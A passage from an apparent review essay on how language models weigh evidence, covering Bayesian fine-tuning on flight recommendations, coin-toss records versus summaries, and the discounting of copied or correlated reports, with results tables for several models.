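Another approach is to train the model instead of adding reminders to its prompts. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) did this in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using a task that involves accumulating evidence rather than weighing sources. In each of five rounds, the model sees three new flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one, then learns which one a simulated user prefers. It has to infer from these choices what the user cares about.

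The ideal observer starts by treating 624 possible sets of preferences as equally likely. After each choice the user makes, it rules out the sets that would have led to a different choice and bases its next recommendation on those that remain. It picks the user's preferred flight 58 per cent of the time after one round and 81 per cent after five. Untrained models learned little from the extra rounds. Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37 per cent, barely above the 33 per cent expected from guessing, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 45 to 51 per cent. Human participants, who worked with a smaller set of simulated users, rose from 39 to 47 per cent.

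Qiu and colleagues then trained three open models in two ways. One version of each model learned to recommend the flight the user preferred. The other learned to give the ideal observer's recommendation, which was often wrong, particularly in the early rounds. They call this second method Bayesian teaching. The table shows accuracy in the final round, including on two tasks not used in training.

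| Task | Model | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the ideal observer's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Flights | Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Flights | Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |
| Hotels | Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Hotels | Llama 3 8B | 41% | 56% | 65% |
| Hotels | Qwen 2.5 7B | 36% | 48% | 59% |
| Web shopping | Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 61% | 73% |
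| Web shopping | Llama 3 8B | 59% | 63% | 70% |
| Web shopping | Qwen 2.5 7B | 43% | 66% | 69% |

Training on the ideal observer's recommendations, which are sometimes wrong, works better than training on correct answers, probably because the recommendations depend only on what the model can see, whereas the correct answers also depend on preferences the user hasn't yet revealed. Suppose that, on the evidence so far, the user will choose the first flight with probability 0.5, the second with 0.3 and the third with 0.2. The ideal observer recommends the first every time, but a model trained on correct answers gets the first as its target in only half of such cases. With unlimited examples it could still learn that the first is the best guess, but the researchers used only ten five-round interactions for each simulated user.

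The transfer to web shopping is the most impressive result, because the task uses real products with long descriptions and nobody has an exact ideal observer for it. Training directly on shopping data worked even better. The trained models also improved from round to round with 500 human users, and some did better than the ideal observer. The ideal observer wrongly assumes that people always choose according to their preferences.

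Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, tested whether trained Gemma models use all the information they represent. On the test set, the version trained on the ideal observer's answers agreed with the ideal observer 84 per cent of the time, and the version trained on correct answers did so 69 per cent of the time. The researchers then used probes, simple formulas that estimate from a model's internal activity what it has inferred about the user, and applied the ideal decision rule to these estimates. The resulting answers agreed with the ideal observer 86 per cent of the time for the first version and 78 per cent for the second. The version trained on correct answers therefore seems to hold information about the user that it doesn't fully use, much as a model might recognise the more reliable source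 without acting on it.

A probe can find information that plays no part in a model's decisions, so the researchers also altered the internal activity directly. They shifted it towards the pattern typical of a user with a particular preference, such as short flights, and checked whether the recommendation changed only when it should. On a measure that weights both cases equally, whether the recommendation should change or stay the same, the version trained on the ideal observer's answers scored 77 per cent and the version trained on correct answers scored 52 per cent, which is close to chance. The second version's score rose only to 61 per cent when the researchers inserted patterns from the first, so the two versions differ both in what they have inferred and in how they use that information.

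Neither study tested conflicting sources with different reliabilities. The closest results concern how informative the evidence is. If two flights differ only in price, a user's choice between them reveals more about how much the user cares about price than a choice between flights that differ in everything. Qiu and colleagues found that Gemma became more sensitive to such differences after training, especially when trained on the ideal observer's answers. Tsvilodub and colleagues made some of the user's choices random. One random choice out of five did not significantly affect agreement with the ideal observer, but three significantly lowered it.

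The training also taught choices better than probabilities. Both trained versions of Gemma put more probability on their preferred flight than the ideal observer did. This would matter for combining sources, where the size of each contribution counts as well as its direction. Developers could train on the ideal observer's probabilities instead of its top choice. These probabilities are easy to calculate for sources with stated accuracies or track records. A test with new wordings and new combinations of reliabilities would show whether the model had learned to weigh sources or only to handle the training format.

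## Records, summaries and the amount of evidence behind them

An answer doesn't show how much evidence it rests on. Suppose one observer has seen a coin of unknown bias land heads once in two tosses, and another has seen twenty heads in forty. By the (k + 1)/(n + 2) rule for track records, both should give heads a probability of 0.5 on the next toss. If that toss is heads, the first observer should move to 0.6 and the second only to about 0.51. Most of the experiments so far recorded a model's answer only once, after all the evidence was in, so they would miss a model that gives the right answer but would revise it much too little or too much after seeing new evidence.

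### Strength and weight

The psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky made a similar distinction in a 1992 paper. The strength of evidence is how extreme it is, such as the warmth of a letter of recommendation or the proportion of tosses that came up heads. Its weight is how much it should be trusted, which depends on the credibility of the letter's writer or the number of tosses. Tversky summarizes the work in *Decision Under Conflict* (1992), where he proposes that people attend to strength and neglect weight, so they are overconfident after a striking result from a small sample and underconfident after a mild result from a large one.

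One of the experiments appears in a draft of the paper that Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, attached to an earlier report. Sixteen Stanford students imagined spinning a coin that favours one side three times out of five, without knowing which side. They read the results of 3 to 33 spins and gave the probability that the coin favoured heads. After h heads and t tails in n spins, with both sides equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

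log-odds that the coin favours heads = (h − t) log(0.6/0.4) = n × (h − t)/n × log 1.5

Here n is the weight of the evidence and (h − t)/n is its strength, and doubling either doubles the log-odds. The students' answers were nearly six times as sensitive to strength as to weight. The correct probability is 77 per cent after either three heads in three spins or ten heads in seventeen, but the students' median answers were 85 per cent for the first and 59.5 per cent for the second. After 19 heads in 33 spins, where heads lead by five, the correct probability is 88 per cent, but the median answer was 60 per cent, which would be correct if heads led by one.

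In this task, the number of spins affects the answer immediately. When the question is how likely the next toss is to be heads, two tosses and forty tosses can give the same answer, and the answers differ only after more evidence arrives.

### Counting weight in observations

Li, Wu, Chen and Zheng, in *Same Answer, Different Future*, therefore give a model some evidence about a coin, add m new tosses, and measure how far the old and the new evidence each move the answer. If π is the proportion of heads in the old evidence and κ the proportion in the new tosses, they fit

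answer = c + aπ + Sκ

over many combinations of the two. The slope a is the influence that the old evidence still has, and S is the influence of the new tosses. Each new toss contributes S/m, so the old evidence has as much influence as

w = m · a/S

new tosses. This is its weight, counted in observations.

An ideal observer with a flat prior, who has seen n old tosses, simply pools the heads:

answer = (nπ + mκ + 1)/(n + m + 2)

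The slopes are then a = n/(n + m + 2) and S = m/(n + m + 2). The ratio a/S is n/m, so w = n, and evidence from 64 old tosses counts as much as evidence from 64 new ones. The table shows the ideal answers when 16 new tosses follow 64 old ones.

| | 4 heads in 16 new tosses | 12 heads in 16 new tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 16 heads in 64 old tosses | 0.256 | 0.354 |
| 48 heads in 64 old tosses | 0.646 | 0.744 |

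Raising the old proportion from 0.25 to 0.75 raises the answer by 0.390, so a is 0.78. The same rise in the new proportion raises the answer by 0.098, so S is 0.195. The old evidence is therefore worth 16 × 0.78/0.195 = 64 observations. If a model responded just as strongly to the old tosses but twice as strongly to the new ones, its old evidence would be worth only 32 observations.

Inverse-variance weighting gives the same result as weighting by the number of tosses, because the error variance of a proportion shrinks as 1/n. A proportion from 64 tosses is four times as reliable as one from 16, and should get a weight of 0.8 while the other gets 0.2.

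### The same tosses in two forms

Li and colleagues tested nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. Some prompts contained a record, which lists every coin toss in order, and others contained a summary, such as "16 heads and 48 tails". The order of the tosses is irrelevant to the coin's bias, so an ideal observer treats a record and its summary as the same evidence. Other prompts reported a source's estimate of the probability of heads (a told rate) or instructed the model to assume a certain probability. The new evidence was usually 16 tosses, written out on a separate line, and either a quarter or three quarters of them were heads.

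The models then estimated, without reasoning first, either the number of heads expected in the next 100 tosses (the count question) or the probability of heads on the next toss (the next-toss question). An ideal observer would give the same figure for both.

In the simplest test, which needs no regression, the researchers chose records and summaries of 64 tosses that led a model to estimates within two percentage points of each other on the next-toss question. They then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of the six smaller models, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the record. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after the record as after the summary. Qwen3-32B was the only one whose estimate moved equally far after both, and it moved by about the right amount.

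The next table gives the weight of 64 tosses in six of the nine models. Every figure should be 64.

| Model | Record, count question | Summary, count question | Record, next-toss question | Summary, next-toss question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
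| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The nine models weighted 64 tosses as if they were 20 to 53 observations when given a record, and 9 to 151 when given a summary. Larger models came no closer to 64, with weights off by an average factor of 2.5 in the three largest and 2.1 in the six smaller ones. On the next-toss question, the three largest gave a record and its summary about equal weight, but that weight was only a third to a half of what it should have been.

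In the smallest models, the number of tosses made little difference. On the count question, Llama-3.1-8B gave a summary of 8 tosses a weight of 71 and a summary of 64 tosses a weight of 52, with wide margins of error on both. The students in the coin experiment also neglected sample size, but less thoroughly. Qwen3.8-27B adjusted too much for the number of tosses. In the same trials, its weight for a summary rose from 14 to 205 as the stated number of tosses rose from 8 to 64.

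After a summary and 16 new tosses, Qwen3-235B repeated the summary's proportion unchanged in 74 per cent of its answers to the count question. Its other answers used the new tosses in various ways, such as pooling the two sets. A weight of 100 therefore doesn't mean that a model slightly underused the new tosses each time. This behaviour is closer to switching than to integration, and resembles that of the models that copied the middle of a stated interval when locating a marker on a ruler.

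The form of the new evidence also mattered. Sixteen further tosses moved the estimate about twice as far when the prompt gave their totals as when it listed them, in the models where the researchers could compare the two forms. When Llama-3.1-8B simply predicted the next outcome in the sequence, it responded to 16 new tosses on a separate line almost twice as strongly as an ideal observer would, but did not respond to the same tosses when they continued the line of the original record.

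These results suggest that when an assistant replaces a long history with a short summary to save space, it may give the same answer as it would with the full history at first, but a different one after a few more observations. Adding the number of observations to the summary won't necessarily help, because the summaries tested already included it. No single correction would work for every model, since some gave summaries too much weight and others too little.

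### Told rates and instructions

With the coin, the source and the tosses unchanged, the wording of the question had its largest effect on the weight models gave to a rate they were told. On the count question, Llama-3.1-8B didn't revise the told rate at all after 16 new tosses, and Qwen3-8B treated it as worth 288 observations. On the next-toss question, Llama-3.1-8B treated it as worth 54 observations and Qwen3-8B as worth 10. The weight was also lower on the next-toss question in the other four of the six smaller models, by factors of about 3 to 16.

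When a model is told to assume a probability, it isn't supposed to revise it, so the instruction should have infinite weight. On the count question, no model revised the probability. On the next-toss question, four of the six smaller models revised it to some extent, and Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B gave the instruction only about as much weight as 50 tosses.

The prompts gave the source's past accuracy as either 95 or 55 per cent, which is too vague to fix a single ideal weight for a told rate. Li and colleagues use a simple interpretation, in which the source's figure s is exactly right with probability r and otherwise tells the observer nothing. Before any tosses, the ideal answer is

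rs + (1 − r)/2

If the source gives 0.75, this gives 0.74 for the 95 per cent source and 0.64 for the 55 per cent one. The new tosses are also evidence about whether the source is right. After 12 heads in 16 tosses, the probability that it is right rises to 99 per cent for the better source and 82 per cent for the worse. After 4 heads in 16, it falls to about 1 per cent for the better source and under 0.1 per cent for the worse. An ideal observer therefore gives the worse source less weight from the start, and gives either source almost no weight once the tosses clearly contradict it.

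Among the six smaller models, only Qwen3-32B showed both parts of this pattern on the count question. Before the new tosses, its estimate moved 0.99 points for each one-point change in the better source's figure and 0.82 points for each one-point change in the worse source's. After the tosses, it kept 83 per cent of the better source's influence and 45 per cent of the worse one's. Qwen3-8B gave both sources equal weight at first, but afterwards kept 77 per cent of the better source's influence and 30 per cent of the worse one's. Qwen3.8-27B discounted the worse source at the start and then kept about 30 per cent of each source's influence. Gemma-3-12B discounted the worse source but didn't drop it when the tosses contradicted it, and Llama-3.1-8B did neither.

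The stated accuracy therefore affected most of the models, as it did in the multiple-choice tests, but at different stages. The first estimates alone would suggest that it has no effect on Qwen3-8B.

Li and colleagues also changed the models' predictions by directly altering their internal activity (activation steering). Sixteen new tosses largely erased this change in the two 8-billion-parameter models but not in Qwen3.8-27B.

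### Writing out the counts

The researchers suggest that the models don't store a count of the evidence behind an answer. They recompute it from the text each time they answer, and the weight depends on what they recover. To test this, the researchers hid the first 48 of 64 outcomes from the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that process the text after the record. The weight of the record fell from about 14 observations to 4, and its influence on the current prediction fell by a similar proportion. This fits the explanation, but the model could still store the weight somewhere that the test didn't reach.

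Written reasoning provides a better test, because if the problem is that the model has no count to work from, writing the count down should fix it. Three models answered the next-toss question both directly and after reasoning. When they answered directly, they gave 64 tosses a weight of 17 to 30 if the tosses were presented as a record, and 16 to 107 if they were presented as a summary. After reasoning, the weights were between 58 and 67 for both records and summaries. In nearly all cases the models had written down the old and new counts, added them, and calculated one proportion from the total. For example, one model added 4 heads in 16 new tosses to 7 heads in 16 old ones, and answered 11/32, or 34 per cent.

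However, the models often miscounted long records. When they saw a record of 64 tosses and 16 new ones, their answers matched the true pooled proportion 64 to 79 per cent of the time, compared with 94 to 99 per cent when they saw a summary instead of the record. When a miscount changed the implied answer, Qwen3.8-27B gave the answer that followed from its own count in 179 of 183 cases, and Qwen3-32B did so in 33 of 38. In one case, Qwen3-32B counted 26 heads in a record that contained 27 and answered 41 per cent instead of 42.

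A counting error like this barely affects the weight, since the model still uses a total of 64 tosses. A model can miscount the evidence and still combine it correctly. Counting also takes a lot of text. Models wrote 2.3 to 2.8 times as much when reasoning about a record as when reasoning about its summary, and Qwen3.5-122B typically wrote more than 11,000 tokens for 80 coin tosses.

A told rate gives the models nothing to count, and reasoning didn't lead them to agree on a method. Qwen3.8-27B ignored the source and used only the new tosses in about half of its answers. Qwen3-32B most often calculated how likely the source was to be right. Qwen3.5-122B used the tosses alone about as often as it averaged them with the told rate, weighting by the source's stated accuracy.

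Three commercial models gave weights much closer to 64 than most of the open models did. With reasoning switched off, GPT-6 Sol gave a record of 64 tosses a weight of 67 or 72, depending on the question, and gave a summary a weight of 49 or 39. Gemini 4 Argon gave both forms weights of 58 to 64. Its reasoning was also switched off, but it still reasoned on 5 per cent of prompts. Claude Opus 5.5, which nearly always reasoned briefly, gave both forms a weight of 66.

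So the nine open models' failure to improve with size is not a limit on language models in general. We cannot tell from GPT-6 Sol's replies whether it reaches its weights by some internal form of counting. The comparison with the open models is also inexact, because the commercial models received the question in the user's message instead of at the start of their own reply. That change alone altered Qwen3-235B's answers to the next-toss question. It had given a summary and a record similar weights, but with the question in the user's message it gave the summary 2.7 times as much.

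### Choosing what to look at

In the coin experiments the researchers chose the evidence, whereas Guiomar, Torre and colleagues let people and models gather it themselves in *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026). The player has four buttons that each show red or green when pressed. One button shows red 90 per cent of the time and the other three 50 per cent. Up to three buttons are unavailable in each round, and after 2 to 15 presses the player has to name the biased button.

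Drawing the right conclusion from the presses is straightforward. A red result multiplies the odds that the pressed button is the biased one, against any other button, by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and a green result multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Choosing which button to press next is harder, because the player doesn't know how many rounds remain or which buttons will be available. The researchers therefore trained a separate program to press buttons nearly optimally.

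A player's shortfall relative to the near-optimal program has two parts. The inference loss is what the player would gain by keeping the same button presses but making the final guess that Bayes' rule supports. The sampling loss is the rest of the gap, which comes from pressing less informative buttons.

Forty-six people played 100 games each and named the right button about 61 per cent of the time, about as often as the best model, GPT-5 Mini. The top quarter of the people did about 7 points better. When models reasoned at greater length, their inference loss fell by about as much as their success rate rose, while their sampling loss fell only modestly. Some reasoning models drew better conclusions from their presses than people did, but none chose its presses as well as the top quarter of people.

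Guiomar and colleagues also fitted a simple model of memory, in which the evidence accumulated so far is

new total = (1 − β) × old total + evidence from the latest press

on the log-odds scale. A player with β = 0 remembers everything equally well, one with a positive β gradually forgets, and one with a negative β gives early evidence too much weight. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with little or no reasoning, β was 0.14, so a press from ten rounds earlier counted only 22 per cent as much as the latest one. With extended reasoning, β was 0.003 and the figure was 97 per cent. The researchers did not analyse the reasoning itself, so it isn't clear whether the models improved by keeping written tallies, as they did with the coin.

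Forgetting might partly explain why the open models gave long records too little weight. But a summary presents all the old evidence at once, so forgetting doesn't explain why Qwen3-8B gave a summary even less weight than a record on the next-toss question.

A second fitted parameter measures how strongly the accumulated evidence guides the choice of the next button. It was 0.61 for the near-optimal program, between 0.38 and 0.62 for people, and 0.12 or less for every language model, even with extended reasoning. For most of the models it was zero. The models chose buttons almost without regard to what they had already seen, including some that used the results very well when answering.

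## Reports that share an origin

In the coin experiments every toss was a separate event, so 16 tosses counted as 16 observations. Reports are harder to count. When three newspapers print the same agency story, their readers have three reports but only one reporter's observations. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found a near-copy from another outlet for 18.9 per cent of them. The true share is probably higher, because the sample contained only about 28 per cent of the full collection, so the search must have missed many copies.

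An observer who treats copies of a report as independent confirmation becomes overconfident. But treating everything from one source as a single report can also be a mistake, because a second report may add to or correct the first.

### Several readings of one thermometer

Suppose three people read the same greenhouse thermometer through a steamed-up window. The thermometer's error has a variance of 4, and each person adds an independent reading error, also with a variance of 4, so a single reading has a variance of 8. Averaging the three readings reduces the readers' part of the variance to 4/3 but leaves the thermometer's part at 4, because all three readings share the thermometer's error. The average therefore has a variance of 4 + 4/3 ≈ 5.33. If each person had read a different thermometer, with independent errors of the same variance, the average would have a variance of 8/3 ≈ 2.67.

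In general, let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two reports. Here it is 4/8 = 0.5, the share of the variance that comes from the thermometer. If each report has a variance of v, the average of k reports has a variance of v(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. An average of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent reports would have the same variance. The three readings are therefore worth 3/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 independent ones. Shao and colleagues credit this rule, which applies to Gaussian errors, to a 1985 paper by Clemen and Winkler. The table gives the number of independent reports that correlated ones are worth.

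| Correlation ρ | 3 reports | 10 reports | Upper limit, 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | none |
| 0.3 | 1.88 | 2.70 | 3.33 |
| 0.6 | 1.36 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the three readings average 20 degrees and a single reading from a second, identical thermometer is 26, an ideal observer gives the average 1.5 times the weight of the single reading and answers 22.4 degrees. Someone who treated all four readings as independent would answer 21.5.

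Asking a model the same question many times has the same limit. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) had a small language model work out fictional companies' revenues from short memos whose figures were slightly wrong. A formula then pooled the model's answers into an estimate with a 95 per cent interval. When the formula treated the answers as independent, the interval contained the true revenue 94 per cent of the time with one reading of one memo, but only 26 per cent with 32 readings of the same memo. With 16 readings of 16 different memos, the interval contained the true revenue 93 per cent of the time.

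The 32 readings shared the memo's inaccuracy, and the model also tended to repeat its own mistakes, with a correlation of 0.72 between its reading errors on the same memo. Together, these two effects imply a ρ of about 0.81, so 32 readings of a memo provide only about as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

### Yes-or-no reports from one source

For yes-or-no reports the discount is different. Shao and colleagues calculate it for a hidden state that is either 1 or 0. Two sources each take one reading of the state. A reading is right with probability a, and the two readings err independently. Each source then issues three reports of its reading, and each report reverses the reading with probability e. A single report is therefore right with probability

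r = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

The researchers kept r at 0.65 and varied δ, the correlation between the correctness of two reports from the same source. At δ = 0 the readings are always right and all the errors arise in the reports, so the reports are independent evidence even though they share a source. At δ = 1 every report repeats the reading exactly.

The value of three agreeing reports follows from Bayes' rule. At δ = 0.3, a is 0.749 and e is 0.199. If the state is 1, a source reports 1 three times either because its reading was right and no report reversed it, or because its reading was wrong and all three did:

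0.749 × 0.801³ + 0.251 × 0.199³ = 0.387

If the state is 0, the same calculation with a and 1 − a exchanged gives 0.135. Three agreeing reports therefore multiply the odds by 2.87. One report multiplies them by 1.86, and three independent reports would multiply them by 6.40. Dividing log 2.87 by log 1.86 gives 1.70, so the three reports together should count as much as 1.70 independent reports.

| δ | Added by second agreeing report | Added by third | Weight of all three | Gaussian rule with ρ = δ |
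|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 0.527 | 0.176 | 1.702 | 1.875 |
| 0.6 | 0.243 | 0.031 | 1.274 | 1.364 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The third report adds less than it does under the Gaussian rule because the reports only give information about the source's reading, and two agreeing reports already leave little doubt about it. At δ = 0.3, knowing the reading itself would be worth 1.77 reports, and three reports almost reach that limit.

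If a source's reports split two to one, they are worth exactly one report for the majority side at every δ below 1. The probability of a given split is

a(1 − e)²e + (1 − a)e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)r

if the majority is right, and e(1 − e)(1 − r) if it is wrong. The factor e(1 − e) cancels and leaves r/(1 − r), the same as for a single report. The discount for a shared source therefore applies only when its reports agree.

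### Four models and the exact answer

Shao and colleagues gave four commercial models 2,976 such cases, 744 at each level of δ. Each prompt included the prior, the values of a, e, r and δ, an explanation of the mechanism, and a source label for every report. The models had to give the probability that the state was 1.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, both set to reason briefly, came within 0.001 of the exact probability in 2,974 and 2,975 cases, respectively. Claude Haiku 5.5, with its reasoning mode off, overcounted, giving a source whose reports agreed weights of 3.9, 2.6, 2.2 and 2.9 at the four levels, when the exact weights are 3, 1.7, 1.3 and 1. At the last level, where a source's reports could only repeat one reading, three reports counted almost as much in Haiku's answers as three independent ones. Two older open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B, gave such reports weights of 3.4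 and 5.5.

GPT-6 Luna, with no reasoning, made the opposite mistake. More than half of its answers repeated the prior. At the two middle levels, it gave an agreeing source weights of 0.67 and 0.78, less than a single report should get.

Written calculation probably explains much of the difference between models. In a later run on 998 of the cases, the researchers told the models not to show their reasoning. Haiku's average output fell from 189 tokens to 15, and the number of its answers within 0.001 of the exact answer fell from 375 to 75.

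The prompt also made the problem easier by supplying every number. When a verbal description of how strongly the reports depended on each other replaced a, e and δ, Opus and Sol matched the exact answer in 319 and 435 of the 998 cases. They no longer had the information needed for an exact answer, so the misses aren't failures. At δ = 0.3, Opus still gave an agreeing source a weight of 1.86, close to the exact 1.70.

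### When counting each source once does harm

A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source and treat it as right with probability 0.65.

This rule gives the exact answer at δ = 1, but at δ = 0 it discards four of six independent reports. Suppose all six reports are 1 and both states were equally likely beforehand. The exact odds are 1.857⁶, or 41 to 1, a probability of 0.976. The rule counts only two reports, which gives odds of 3.4 to 1 and a probability of 0.775. When a source's reports disagree, the earliest report, which the rule keeps, may also be the one in the minority.

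We can calculate the error from such a rule before testing a model. The table gives the average squared distance from the exact probability for three rules and for Haiku with and without the instruction.

| δ | Count every report | Count each source's earliest | Count each source's majority once | Haiku, no instruction | Haiku, told to count the earliest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.043 |
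| 0.3 | 0.009 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.019 | 0.025 |
| 0.6 | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.001 | 0.022 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 0.030 | 0 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.001 |

Opus and Sol followed the instruction in every case. Their own answers had been almost perfect, so following it gave them the rule's full error, which was 0.044 at δ = 0. That is a third of the error an ideal observer makes on these questions. If they had used their probabilities to choose between 0 and 1, they would have been right 7 percentage points less often.

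Haiku also followed the instruction closely. This improved its results at the two higher levels of δ, where its own overcounting caused larger errors than the rule did, but worsened them at the two lower levels.

Luna's error at δ = 0 fell from 0.079 to 0.065, although Luna gave the rule's answer in only one of the 415 cases where that answer differed from the prior. The instruction apparently moved some of Luna's answers away from the prior, on average in a useful direction. Across the four models at δ = 0, the better a model followed the instruction, the less the instruction helped it.

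The researchers also tried a gentler note, telling the model that copies add nothing, that the value of different reports from one source depends on how they arose, and that it should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. This note raised a commercial model's average error by at most 0.0002, but it also corrected less. At δ = 1, it reduced Haiku's error by 0.003, compared with 0.030 for the instruction.

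Statements about sources can also have the side effect of weakening the influence of genuinely distinct documents. In *Copies or Sources?* (2026), which Shao and colleagues cite, Gao and colleagues found reductions of 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds, compared with the 0.41 that a source with 60 per cent accuracy should contribute.

### Copies and confirmation can look the same

In these tests, the prompt described how the reports arose. Bara proves that an observer can't work this out from the reports and their accuracies alone.

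Suppose the two answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely, and two reports are each right with probability p > 1/2. No rule that uses only the reports and p can give the correct probability both when the reports are independent and when the second is a copy of the first.

For the proof, suppose both reports say yes. If the second is a copy, it adds nothing, and the probability of yes is p. If the reports are independent, the probability is

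p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

which is higher. The observer sees exactly the same thing in both situations and so has to give the same answer in both. Wherever that answer lies, its distance from at least one of the correct probabilities is half the gap between them or more:

p(1 − p)(2p − 1) / (2(p² + (1 − p)²))

When p is 0.7, the correct probability is 0.700 if one report copies the other and 0.845 if the two are independent. The best compromise, 0.772, is wrong by 0.072 in both cases. Choosing an answer at random doesn't help, because the expected distances from the two correct probabilities add up to at least the gap between them.

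An observer can do better by assuming how common copying is. Suppose the second report has an even chance of being a copy. Copies always agree, while two independent reports that are each right 70 per cent of the time agree only 58 per cent of the time. Agreement therefore raises the probability of copying to 63 per cent, and the ideal answer is 0.753. With other starting assumptions, the ideal answer could be anywhere between 0.700 and 0.845.

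If a benchmark gives two agreeing reports and their accuracies but does not specify how the reports are related, there is no single ideal answer to compare the model's with. A model that outputs 0.75 may be giving too little weight to independent reports, giving too much weight to copies, or sensibly allowing for both possibilities. If the benchmark's designers assume independence without saying so, they will penalize models that allow for copying. Naming different sources does not establish that their reports are independent. As Bara points out, separate datasets can sample the same population, and separate sensors can be affected by the same environmental disturbance.

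The prompt could instead show the two sources' past reports on the same questions, along with the true answers. The theorem concerns a single pair of reports, but over many questions shared mistakes can reveal copying. Two independent sources that are each right 70 per cent of the time are both wrong on 9 per cent of questions, while a source and its copy are both wrong on 30 per cent.

The text of the reports can also hint at whether they share an origin, but not reliably. In another experiment, Bara used a program to group four reports by the similarity of their wording. Rewriting the explanations in different styles increased the average number of groups by 1.4, whereas drawing the reports from four memos instead of one increased it by only 0.04. The rewriting was deliberately artificial, so ordinary reports may be easier to sort by origin.

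Metales and colleagues used a program to detect near-copies. On real articles, it found 92 per cent of lightly edited reprints but none of the 600 versions that three language models had reworded. A second test, which checked whether a later article introduced new names, dates and figures, found 81 to 91 per cent of the reworded versions. But it identified only 17 per cent of pairs in which journalists had worked from the same source, because journalists usually add details of their own.

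### Repetition, new speakers and new evidence

When a prompt does state where reports come from, some models use the information well. Zhang and colleagues, whose main experiment swapped track records, also varied the origin of agreeing reports. They compared a single message with the same message repeated, then with two messengers passing on the same original record, and then with two messengers passing on separate records. The messengers add no observations, so only the separate record should matter. The table shows how many percentage points each step moved the models' choices. A minus sign means they moved in the opposite direction.

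| Model | Repeating the message | Adding a messenger | Adding a separate record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.0 | 8.3 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |

All six models responded most to separate evidence, and GPT-5.4 came closest to ignoring everything else. Repeating the message and adding a messenger together shifted Claude Opus 4.7's choices as much as separate evidence did. Repetition made GPT-6 Sol less likely to choose the reported answer, which is also a mistake if the repeated message contains nothing new.

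In another part of the benchmark, where track records and the quality of the evidence also varied, separate evidence moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by only 0.7 points. This is probably because track records moved them by 94 points, so other considerations could rarely change the outcome. The weight a model gives to shared origins in one set of prompts therefore can't be assumed to hold in others.

The researchers later added a rule to the prompts that warned against counting repeated reports as independent. The rule increased the effect of separate evidence by 19 to 22 points in three Qwen models, but it did not make Qwen3.5-27B ignore repetition. Repeating a message moved that model's choices by about 1 point with the original prompt, and by 17 points in the opposite direction with the rule and the restated facts.

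### Reprints and notes about their origin

Metales and colleagues tested the more common situation, in which nobody tells the model how the reports are related. They showed four models news reports containing 80 false claims about invented people and asked whether each claim was true. The models had no other knowledge of these people, and they accepted true claims at nearly the same rates. The table shows the share of false claims each model accepted.

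| Evidence in the prompt | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical reports, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three identical reports, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three differently worded reports | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three identical reports and a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

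Three reprints had a large effect on the two small models. Some increase is defensible, because an outlet that reprints a story may have checked it, and a small change in confidence can flip a yes-or-no answer. But missing information about the reports' origin can't explain the increase when the note gives that origin, and the note had no significant effect on either small model. For Llama, the number of outlets seems to have mattered more than the number of reports, since three copies from one outlet persuaded it no more often than a single report did.

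Gemini 2.5 Pro understood the note but did not count the three copies as one report. It accepted 64 per cent of claims after one report and none after three copies with the note. Metales and colleagues conclude that it treated the note as a warning. The forced choice exaggerates the drop in acceptance, though. When the model could also answer "unsure", its acceptance rate fell only from 11 per cent to zero.

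Removing the copies before the model sees them avoids relying on how it responds to a note. In a simulated news stream made from real articles with inserted claims, phi4 accepted between 57 and 67 per cent of false claims without this filter. When it saw only one report from each detected group of copies, it accepted 9 per cent if the copies were exact and 34 per cent if another model had reworded them and added invented details. The filter also lowered its acceptance of true claims by 2.4 percentage points.

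### One record or four

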